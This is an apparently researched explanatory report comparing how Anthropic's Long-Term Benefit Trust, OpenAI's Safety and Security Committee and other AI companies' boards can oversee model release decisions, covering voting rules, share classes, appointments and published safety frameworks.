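There are six directors, because Kreps's seat is empty. The three whom the trust elected vote for the delay, while Razavi and the two Amodeis vote against it. A motion at a Delaware company normally needs a majority of the directors present, so a 3 to 3 vote fails and the company releases the model on Friday. Under the charter that loops read, the chief executive breaks a tie as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest. He voted against the delay, so the motion fails with or without his tie-breaking vote.

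The chief executive's extra vote matters when the board has to approve something. Suppose Anthropic's case for the model depends on competitors having released similar ones, so the Risk Report needs the board's approval, and the directors again split 3 to 3. Without a rule for ties, the board would not have approved the report. With the rule, the chief executive could cast the deciding vote for a report he had already approved as an executive. The trustees could still refuse their own approval, which is separate from the board's.

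If the empty seat went to someone who shares Narasimhan's doubts, the delay would pass by 4 votes to 3, and the chief executive would have no tie to break. This is how the trust's majority is supposed to work, but it has no votes to spare. If Hastings decided that the safeguards were good enough, the motion would fail by 3 votes to 4, even though the trust elected most of the directors. With the seat still empty, the three directors elected by the trust would all have to agree and also win over Razavi or one of the Amodeis.

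The chief executive presumably couldn't break a tie in a vote on his own dismissal, because he would have a conflict of interest. If he stayed out of the meeting, a vote of 3 to 2 would be enough to remove him. If he attended and voted against his removal, the vote would be 3 to 3 and he would keep his job.

It's unclear whether the tie-breaking rule survived the share sale. In early October, loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the sale closed, and the founders' special share required new terms. HeadTopics describes the seventh director as having "a potentially tie-breaking vote", which may mean only that an odd number of directors can't split evenly. If the rule were gone, the trust would benefit when the board has to approve something, because a tied vote would then block approval. It wouldn't help Narasimhan, whose motion to delay fails on a tie with or without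 the rule.

The requirement for the nominating committee's consent could make ties more common. It isn't clear whether Kreps's old seat is the one that now needs this consent. If it is, the committee could keep the seat empty by rejecting every candidate the trust proposes. The prospectus promises the trust a majority of the "authorized" seats on the board, and an empty seat counts towards that majority but provides no vote to delay a model.

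## Who can overrule the trust, and how has it used its power?

Since 2023, Anthropic's stockholders have been able to change or end its trust by a large enough vote, without the trustees' consent. The company kept the full terms private until October 2026. Its seven founders now hold most of the general votes, and they can probably overrule the trust if enough employees vote with them. The trust appears to have appointed four directors, mostly later than it could have, and there is no public record of it acting against management.

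### The objection from 2024

A critic wrote in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not said how many votes they needed beyond a "supermajority", which could mean 60% or 90%. If a few big investors could gather the votes quickly, the trustees would keep their power only as long as they did nothing those investors disliked. The investors might never have to hold a vote, because trustees who knew about the threat could avoid conflict with them.

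The critic also argued that publishing one percentage would do Anthropic very little harm, so it was most likely withholding the figure because the terms were weak. The secrecy is suggestive at most, since companies keep many contracts private out of habit or because investors ask them to. As a compromise, the critic proposed that an auditor read the trust agreement and publish an opinion of it. The critic objected more to the secrecy than to the override itself, and accepted that somebody might need power over the trust in case it collapsed or did something illegitimate.

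### Why stockholders have a way out

In 2023, Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed the trust, described three ways to make a major change to it. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on the change. The trustees and the directors can also agree on it, but only until the trustees gain the right to elect most of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders can override the trustees and make the change alone, a power the lawyers call a "failsafe" against the trustees' actions.

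Investors would want a failsafe because the trustees choose their own successors, own no shares, and must consent to either of the other two routes. Without it, stockholders could not vote to stop trustees who had become careless or begun to pursue their own cause. Morley and colleagues add that the required majority grows over time because Anthropic would learn from experience and would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

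Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, answered part of the objection in TIME's 2024 article *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He said that Amazon and Google, which had invested billions of dollars, owned no voting shares, so their holdings wouldn't count towards the supermajority. This addressed the most obvious fear, that the two companies could abolish the trust together, but it didn't establish who held the votes.

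A group of stockholders that has owned enough of the company for long enough can also go to court to enforce the trust's terms, and so can Anthropic itself. A purpose trust has no ordinary beneficiaries to sue a trustee who breaks the rules, so Delaware law lets the trust agreement name someone else who can. The critic first suspected a loophole but later reported advice that the arrangement was normal and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. Still, Morley and colleagues mention no similar right for the public, whose interests the trust is meant to protect.

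### What the old charter required

The critic then obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware and published the missing numbers in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could reach the required vote in two ways. The first required approval from the founders, the holders of most of the Series A stock (early investors), and the holders of most of the other voting preferred stock. The second required 75% of all the general votes, excluding the trust's own. If the founders held more than a quarter of those votes, outside investors couldn't have changed the trust without at least one founder's support. Stricter terms would apply a year after the trust gained its full number of directors.

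*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* also required at least 75% of the directors to approve a change to the trust's rights in the charter. On a full board of seven, that meant six directors, so any two elected by the trust could have blocked the change. The trustees could also have replaced a director who was about to vote for it. Morley and colleagues don't mention this requirement, and it makes the failsafe much harder to use than their description suggests.

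The critic remained worried that the trust agreement, a separate document, might contain an easier way to overrule the trust. Morley and colleagues had written that the charter and the agreement used the same process for major changes, which is some reason to doubt that it did. The critic eventually came to think, tentatively, that the voting thresholds were reasonable, but still wanted Anthropic to publish the agreement.

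### What Anthropic disclosed when it listed

Anthropic was courting investors for its share sale while the trust's terms were still secret. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. On 26 October, the company filed its prospectus with 33 other documents. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) lists among them the charter, the bylaws, a stockholders' agreement, and "the trust and founder agreements". The trust agreement therefore became public about three years after Anthropic announced the trust.

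Rijo's list doesn't include the voting agreement that loops thought might restrict the trust's choice of directors. Private companies' voting agreements usually end when the company goes public, so this one may no longer apply. The stockholders' agreement could also contain some of the same terms.

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial rights |
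| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through a company they own together | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
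| T | The trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors | No |

The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which include electing the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Public investors share the other 49.9% with other Class A stockholders, and Anthropic can't reduce the founders' percentage by issuing more Class A stock. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F vote.

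Each founder gets one vote on how to use the Class F share. A majority usually decides, although some decisions need more, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an article on the final prospectus. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs at least three other founders to agree with him. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally go the way other investors voted.

The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which draws on an amended prospectus, lists about 240 million for each founder, including some stock options. Together, these shares make up roughly 10% of the company and raise the founders' combined share of the general votes to about 55%. Rijo reports that Amodei also controls the votes of two charities that own shares.

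*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, in The Straits Times, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company also warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt its financial results. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about pressure from stockholders, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants a check on the founders, two of whom are the chief executive and the president.

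### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

thezvi, whose full name is Zvi Mowshowitz, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. The cover page supports part of this reading. The founders can't use their 50.1% to elect or remove the trust's directors, because Anthropic excludes those directors from the general vote. They would need some other source of votes, and a class of employee stock that votes only on a few special matters is an obvious candidate. According to thezvi, Class E also expires when Class F does, which suggests that Anthropic designed the two to work together.

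The cover page doesn't list the special matters, though, or give the vote needed to change the trust's rights. Libnanews reports that Class T has its own conditions for amendment but doesn't list them. The charter or the trust agreement would give the exact vote. thezvi's reading is probably right, but these descriptions don't confirm it.

The founders' power to change the trust also depends heavily on whether Anthropic kept the old rule that 75% of the directors must approve a change. If it did, two directors who sided with the trust could block a change the founders wanted, however many employees voted for it. If it dropped the rule, the employees might be the only people who could stop the founders from changing the trust.

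Employees receive Class E stock almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. The people with the most votes may therefore care more than most about Anthropic's public purpose. But they also work for the founders, and Rijo reports that they lose the stock if they join a rival. An employee who left for a competitor because Anthropic had become careless about safety would therefore lose their vote when it might be useful.

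OpenAI's directors fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but pressure from investors and staff brought him back within five days, as TIME recounts. Similar pressure could reverse a board decision at Anthropic without anyone using a formal override.

An override would probably be too slow to stop a single launch delay. Suppose the trust filled its empty seat and the directors it had elected delayed the hypothetical hacking model by a month. The founders would have to agree among themselves, call a vote, give notice of it and persuade the employees, and the month might be over by then. An override would be more useful to them in a long dispute, for example if those directors kept refusing releases or tried to replace Amodei.

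The 2024 objection was mainly about outside investors, who might sacrifice safety for profit. They now have much less power, and Anthropic tells buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. The founders are now the people most able to threaten the trust. They may well be more committed to safety than an investment fund, but the trust was supposed to make Anthropic's leaders answer to someone other than themselves.

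The founders' control ends eventually. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic buys back the Class F share for nothing, according to Libnanews. The trust would keep its board seats, and Class A stockholders would elect the other directors. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The company has also planned for Class T stock to disappear or pass to someone else, to "preserve long-term flexibility", Reuters reports. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

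### The directors the trust has chosen

The trust first appointed Jay Kreps, who ran the data software company Confluent and joined the board in May 2024. Reed Hastings followed in May 2025, Chris Liddell in February 2026 and Vas Narasimhan in April 2026. Anthropic credited the trust with appointing all of them except Liddell. When Narasimhan joined, the company announced that directors appointed by the trust were now a majority, which meant four of the seven. Some outside readers thought the fourth might be Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, if the trust had gained control of her seat and not replaced her. loops's later reading of the charter suggests that Liddell is more likely.

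The trust was slow to fill its seats. TIME reported in 2024 that the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, rising to two in July and three in November. On that schedule, the second director joined about ten months late, and Anthropic didn't announce a trust-elected majority until April 2026, 17 months after the trust could first have elected one. Kreps's departure in May ended that majority after a few weeks.

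Some of this has innocent explanations. Good directors are hard to recruit, and the trust was short of members for much of that time because two founding trustees had left by April 2024. But the trustees elect their own replacements, so they were partly responsible for that shortage too.

### The February 2026 rewrite

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic had explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the trust for "key junctures", when its decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. The decision to weaken this pledge, its best-known safety promise, was probably one of these junctures.

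The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, so the trustees should have had a chance to object. Neither their advice nor the directors' votes appear to be public. The trustees may have supported the change because a pause by one company might achieve little if its competitors kept going. According to thezvi, Anthropic takes a similar view in its prospectus, where it presents slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do. The trustees may also have objected privately and lost, or not objected at all.

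The trust's late appointments mattered here. Narasimhan hadn't joined yet, so the board had at most six directors, and the trust had elected no more than three of them. If the chief executive could already break ties, those three could not have blocked the rewrite even if they all voted against it. If directors elected by the trust had held a majority since November 2024, they could have blocked it.

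The trustees gained review and briefing rights two months later, but neither right restores the pledge. They may have asked for these rights in return for accepting the new policy, but it is just as possible that management offered them.

### A backstop or an untested body?

A supporter of the arrangement could argue that trustees who serve as a backstop should rarely need to intervene. Anthropic never expected them to intervene in ordinary decisions. The company also held back some training and testing in 2026, and the trustees have less reason to step in when executives are cautious. Most of the trustees' influence would also be private. Amodei might drop a plan because he expected the trustees' directors to oppose it, and nobody outside would hear about it.

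This is all possible, but a trust that management ignored could look exactly the same from outside, so public silence is weak evidence either way. The trust's appointments are better evidence. The trustees don't need to oppose management in a normal year, but they do need to fill their board seats before an emergency, because three directors can't outvote three others when a dangerous test result arrives.

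The record so far therefore supports the sceptics on one narrow point. The trustees left their strongest power partly unused for well over a year, including when the company made the biggest known change to its safety commitments. The record doesn't show that the trust is powerless or that the trustees do whatever management wants. Publishing the advice they gave on the rewritten commitments would resolve more of the dispute than another description of their independence.

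### Governance experts instead of AI researchers

Critics also doubt that the trust has the right members. thezvi complains that the trustees are better suited to general governance than to AI safety. The same complaint could be made about the directors they chose, none of whom has a background in AI safety. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, left the board when Kreps joined.

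The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, defended this kind of choice when the trustees appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar in January 2026. He said that AI was reshaping economies, security and the balance of power between countries, so the trust needed leaders who understood these changes, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. CNA describes the trust as an adviser on both AI's risks and its effects on society, and a safety researcher may know little about unemployment or war.

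The trustees' main job is to choose directors, which takes judgment about people more than knowledge of machine learning. Ben Bernanke has relevant experience because he led the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks and must decide whether to believe the estimates they make of their own risks using complicated models. Trustees without a technical background can still be concerned about AI's dangers. Bernanke, for example, endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

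A trust of generalists would work well if it elected a few directors who understood the tests. If a Risk Report contained a badly designed test today, the trustees and the directors they chose would mostly depend on Anthropic's staff or an outside reviewer to point out the flaw. Appointing an experienced model evaluator to the empty board seat would address much of this criticism without changing the trust.

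## What can OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee do with a test result?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing a model, even if the model's test results are acceptable under OpenAI's own rules. Anthropic's trust has no such power. However, OpenAI's published procedure doesn't require the committee to vote on each release, so the committee's influence depends largely on whether its members intervene and how early they learn of the results.

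### How the committee became independent

OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), it would review safety processes for 90 days and make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI didn't mention any power to block a release. The committee included four directors: Bret Taylor, the board's chair, who led it; Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Five senior employees also joined, including the head of the Preparedness team, so six of the nine members worked for the company.

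OpenAI announced the committee less than ten days after dissolving its "Superalignment" team. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, had resigned that month and accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, noted that Altman's place on the committee might attract scrutiny after such criticism.

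Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined the committee in June. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that summer, when OpenAI still listed Altman and Taylor as members.

In September 2024, after the 90-day review, OpenAI made the committee independent and put Kolter in charge. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, but Altman, Taylor and the five employees were not on the new list of members. The committee also gained authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It was unclear at first whether the committee could delay a release alone, because OpenAI wrote that it would oversee launches "along with the full board". By February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* attributed the authority to the committee and did not mention the full board.

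OpenAI reported in September 2024 that the committee had reviewed the safety evaluations of its o1 model and the criteria for deciding whether it was fit to launch. The company didn't say whether the committee had asked for any changes.

### The current members

Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined the committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, announced his appointment and named Kolter as chair but didn't list the other members. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are probably still on the committee. Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by its "other members", so it must have at least one member besides him and Kolter.

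Both Kolter and Christiano can read a test result critically. Kolter's research includes automated ways of evaluating AI models, and Christiano has tested advanced models for the US government. Neither member of Anthropic's safety and risk committee has a comparable background. Christiano is keeping his government job as a technical adviser, but in that role he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

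Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and he listed slowing development as one thing a developer could do. He would probably take seriously a proposal to delay a model, but he has only one vote.

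### What happens after the staff recommendation

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its rewritten Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026, so version 2 still sets out how the company decides on a release.

After the Safety Advisory Group makes its recommendation, the chief executive or a designate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The committee becomes involved only after that decision, and nearly everything it does is optional.

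| Step | Who acts | Does it have to happen? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test the model and report the results | Staff | Yes, before releasing any model the framework covers |
| Recommend what to do | Safety Advisory Group | Normally, but the chief executive can decide without it |
| Decide on the release | Chief executive or designate | Yes |
| Give the committee "visibility into processes" | OpenAI | Yes, but OpenAI doesn't define this |
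| Review the decision | The committee | Only if it chooses to |
| Demand reports and information | The committee | Only if it chooses to |
| Reverse the decision or require another course | The board | Only "where necessary" |

The release therefore goes ahead unless somebody objects. If the chief executive approves the invented hacking model on Thursday for a launch on Friday, customers get it even if the committee doesn't meet until the following week. If the committee had to approve releases, the launch would be delayed until its members had met.

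In the last row, OpenAI gives the board, not the committee, the power to reverse a decision. The company's later agreement with California, described below, gives the committee its own power to halt a release, so the framework understates what the members can do.

In September 2024, OpenAI made a firmer promise to keep the committee informed. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and members would get regular reports on current and future models and on monitoring after release. Members would also meet regularly with the safety and security teams. This makes it less likely that a major launch would surprise the committee, but OpenAI didn't promise to brief the committee before the chief executive made a decision, and it didn't define a "major" release.

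OpenAI's more recent wording is no firmer. In November 2026, it wrote that the judgments it makes before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. This may just be loose drafting, but if OpenAI always took these judgments to its directors, it would have an obvious reason to say so.

The committee also has no stated role in some decisions where an independent view would be useful, such as whether OpenAI should relax its own requirements after another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Its framework doesn't require the committee's approval, whereas Anthropic needs approval from its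 board and trust to rely on a similar argument.

Changes to the framework go from the Safety Advisory Group to the chief executive, as releases do. In 2024, OpenAI planned for the committee to approve a safety and security framework with clear criteria for launches. It's unclear whether version 2 is that framework or whether the committee approved it.

### The nonprofit above the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most work) benefits all of humanity. It later raised money through a commercial subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending that control. The business would become an ordinary public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would concentrate on charity.

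The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge OpenAI's restructuring plan because they supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means everyone. After pressure from both offices, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge and completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office would not go to court to oppose the plan.

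The committee belongs to the foundation, so the company's directors can't abolish it or replace its members. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded in a signed agreement that the committee "has and will continue to have" authority to require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. Suppose the invented model had broken into 18 practice networks when the threshold was 20. The committee could still halt its release on the grounds that the testers had allowed only one attempt at each network.

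Under the same agreement, the foundation and the company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could mean that the committee must approve every release, or only that it can block one. The agreement ties the right to existing practice and to a board resolution dated 15 September 2024. That resolution is not public, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan. In *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch, Сизов (2026) says the committee has the final say on releases, which fits either reading.

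The attorneys general also gave the committee's chair, Kolter, more access to information. He can't sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and those of its committees. He receives everything the company's directors regularly get, and anything extra they receive about safety. If management has shown the board a document, he therefore doesn't have to know it exists and ask for it.

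The agreement could also help the committee get tests of its own. The company must give the foundation reasonable access to its models, research and employees without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The committee could presumably use this access to have OpenAI's own researchers rerun the hacking test with ten attempts at each network, even if management thought the first test was good enough.

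Within a year of the restructuring, the foundation also needed at least two directors who were not on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kolter was one, and Christiano is apparently the other. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining both boards, but the foundation, which is more likely to be right about its own appointment, describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board.

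California's version is stricter because it requires at least one "current" director besides the chair to serve only on the foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count, and one of the other directors had to leave the company's board by late October 2026. It's unclear whether anyone did.

### Only the mission

When deciding safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This rule applies to the company's board and to every decision the committee makes. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against other interests.

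Suppose delaying the hacking model by a month would cost $200 million in sales. An Anthropic director may weigh that loss against the danger, but an OpenAI director must disregard what stockholders would lose.

The rule leaves a lot of room for argument, though, because the mission is for AI to benefit humanity, not just to be safe. An executive could tell the committee that a quick release would help companies find weaknesses in their networks before criminals do, that OpenAI needs the $200 million for safety research, or that a delay would give the lead to a less careful competitor. All of these arguments are about the mission, and some of them might be right.

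Not For Private Gain pointed to an OpenAI policy submission that one could read as treating useful AI tools as the main way to advance the mission. On that reading, almost any launch would serve the mission. The campaign preferred the OpenAI Charter, the principles that the company must use to carry out the mission. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start helping it. A director who took the charter seriously would find it harder to justify a release as necessary to stay ahead.

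The rule also doesn't cover everything that affects safety. The campaign regretted that the rule doesn't explicitly include lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests could also conflict with its mission.

### If the committee said no

Suppose OpenAI's chief executive has approved a Friday launch for the model that broke into 26 of the 40 practice networks. Kolter hears about the result at a company board meeting on Tuesday and calls the committee together. If the committee has five members and decides by majority, three votes are enough to halt the release.

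At Anthropic, Vas Narasimhan would have needed a majority of the full board for the same delay, and Dario and Daniela Amodei both vote on that board. OpenAI's chief executive has had no vote on the Safety and Security Committee since September 2024. Its members also don't have to persuade any investors, and investors can't remove them from the foundation's board.

The foundation's full board could still obstruct the committee by changing its authority. A board can normally change the authority it has delegated to a committee, and the agreement with California allows this if the foundation notifies the attorney general before any material change. Doing so to let one launch proceed would therefore be slow and conspicuous. Executives could more easily persuade one or two committee members that the safeguards were good enough.

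### The foundation and Anthropic's trust

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust both choose directors on behalf of the public, but the foundation has more power and a much larger financial interest.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors it appoints | All of the company's directors | Three of seven, and it nominates a fourth |
| Directors it can dismiss | Any of them | The three it appoints alone, and the fourth with the nominating committee's consent |
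| Who else can dismiss those directors | Two-thirds of stockholders, within limits | Apparently nobody, without cause |
| Financial stake | About 26% of the company in October 2025, plus a right to more shares | None |
| Power over a release | Its committee can halt one | No direct power |

Stockholders can't remove more than a third of OpenAI's directors in any twelve months. If the foundation's 26% counts in the vote, the other stockholders would need about nine-tenths of their votes to reach the required two-thirds. That would be difficult, but it would get easier if OpenAI issued more shares and the foundation's percentage fell. Not For Private Gain warned that investors could use the vote to remove a company director who cared too much about the mission. The foundation would choose the replacement, however.

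The foundation's control is also harder to take away than that of Anthropic's trust. The foundation holds a special Class N share (unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock), and only its own board can decide to give that share up. A large enough stockholder vote could change the terms of Anthropic's trust.

But the trust is more independent of the company it oversees. Its trustees don't sit on Anthropic's board, whereas most of the foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's. If the foundation considered dismissing all of the company's directors, most of its own directors would be deciding whether to remove themselves.

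The trust also has nothing to gain financially from a launch, whereas the foundation has a stake that was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. The foundation will receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion, based on the 2025 price. The money would go to charity, not the directors, but Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the prospect could still bias the committee towards releasing models quickly. Directors who expect the charity to cure diseases with the proceeds may be especially inclined to believe that faster growth is good for humanity.

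### The 2026 governance framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Under the framework, the committee's only task is to receive material updates to the policy "for oversight". OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of an update. The committee has no vote on the changes and isn't among the groups and officials who may propose them.

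OpenAI's new policy refers to the Preparedness Framework for the procedure on release decisions, so it doesn't make the committee's review compulsory. It also gives a role to the directors of OpenAI Ireland, who oversee serious risks for the purposes of EU law. OpenAI doesn't explain what would happen if these directors and the committee disagreed about a model.

The policy covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It applies to the risk of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes at least $1 billion in damage, while the older framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model capable of hacking could therefore pose a serious risk under the policy without meeting the framework's definition. The committee can halt the model's release either way, because its authority doesn't depend on a threshold.

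OpenAI's published policy also describes how staff should investigate safety incidents and report them to the authorities. Staff must notify "appropriate internal teams", but the policy doesn't mention telling the committee. The company's internal incident plan may well do so.

### Directors on both boards

In November 2025, Kolter was the only foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board, so every other committee member sat on both. Such a director might approve a sales plan that relied on a new model, then have to decide whether that model was too dangerous to sell. Not For Private Gain doubted that even a conscientious director could reliably keep the two roles separate.

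As part of OpenAI's response, the foundation must require directors who serve on both its board and the company's to take an annual course on their duties to each, so that they act for the mission rather than private interests. The company's own chief compliance officer gives the course with outside lawyers. The course could help a director who is confused about which duty applies, but it can't do much for one who understands the duty and still doesn't want to disappoint colleagues.

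Christiano's appointment is a better answer. The OpenAI Foundation presented him as an independent voice and argued that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". He and Kolter give the committee at least two members without a vote on the company's board. But if the three members from 2024 are all still on the committee and on both boards, they outnumber Christiano and Kolter.

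### Briefings from the people under review

The committee also depends heavily on management for information. Company leaders give the briefings, and even Kolter's automatic access covers only what reaches the company's directors. Contact with safety staff helps, because an engineer might mention that the hacking test had been too short, but those engineers work for the chief executive.

Not For Private Gain argued that the committee needed enough resources to use its powers well. The foundation has the right to call on the company's staff and models, which could provide some of those resources. OpenAI doesn't appear to have disclosed whether the committee has its own staff or budget, or whether it has ever asked for a test.

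### Unpublished decisions

OpenAI promises to publish its own reasons for major releases, but it doesn't commit to publishing whether the committee reviewed a particular model, what the members asked for or how they voted. An outsider therefore can't tell from a release alone whether the committee examined the evidence and agreed or just didn't object.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's short-lived dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a possible counterexample. Private influence could also leave no public trace, as with Anthropic's trust. OpenAI and the committee could clear this up, but they have said very little.

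Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's safety incidents by the time Christiano joined in September 2026. According to Сизов, OpenAI didn't answer when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety since then. A chair may have good reasons to keep advice confidential, especially during an investigation. But Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and outsiders can't yet judge his committee that way.

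## What do boards at other AI companies do with test results?

At most other leading AI companies, managers decide whether a model's test results are good enough for release, and the companies publish little about what their directors see. Naver, a South Korean internet company, is an exception on paper, because its framework gives final decisions to the board or a board committee. Google's parent company has a fairly new board risk committee, but a forum inside Google DeepMind, its main AI lab, approves releases.

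### How twelve companies scored

In the broadest comparison, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in December 2025. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment, 75% for substantial detail, and 90% or more for nearly exemplary treatment. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

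Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. On governance alone, which covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the board does, the median was 20%. Anthropic scored 49% and Google DeepMind 12%. A company that adopted the best governance practices in the group would have scored 75%, and the gap between the typical company and the best available practice was wider than for any other subject. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could already improve governance by borrowing risk committees and audits from banking or aviation, whereas some methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

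Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI companies' frameworks for describing a board-level risk committee. OpenAI and Naver each scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. The paper counts three companies with this kind of oversight, but only two of the frameworks described a risk committee. Stelling and colleagues noted that Anthropic had no designated committee, and gave it 25% because its board approved the safety policy and received test reports.

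A high score doesn't mean directors look at test results. OpenAI got its 90% for a framework that lets its Safety and Security Committee ignore a release. The researchers checked whether companies had committed to a process, not how good the process was. They also point out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, despite having committed to share evaluation results.

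A low score can also be misleading, because a company may have a committee that its framework doesn't mention. Anthropic has since disclosed a safety and risk committee, but this method would give Anthropic no credit for it until the company wrote the committee into its framework.

The researchers disclose that SaferAI, where they worked, had also helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write its framework, which came third overall. Despite its name, G42's "Frontier AI Governance Board" is a group of four managers, including the general counsel, not a committee of directors.

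### Who decides at six companies

| Company | Who decides on a release | What the board is told |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | No published promise to send it each model's results |
| Meta | Company leaders | Little or no board role in the framework |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | Little or no board role in the framework, though internal audit may report to directors |
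| xAI | Unclear | No formal reporting in the framework |
| Naver | The board or its risk management committee has the final decision | Few details about reports |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown |

The rows for Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Naver describe the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read in 2025, which the companies may have revised since.

### Google and Google DeepMind

Suppose the invented model that broke into 26 of 40 practice networks belonged to Google. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), that result might pass an "alert threshold", a warning level that a model is meant to pass before it reaches the capability threshold. Staff would then assess how close the model was to the capability threshold. If the model had reached it, they would write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google could release the model only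 after "the appropriate governance function" had agreed.

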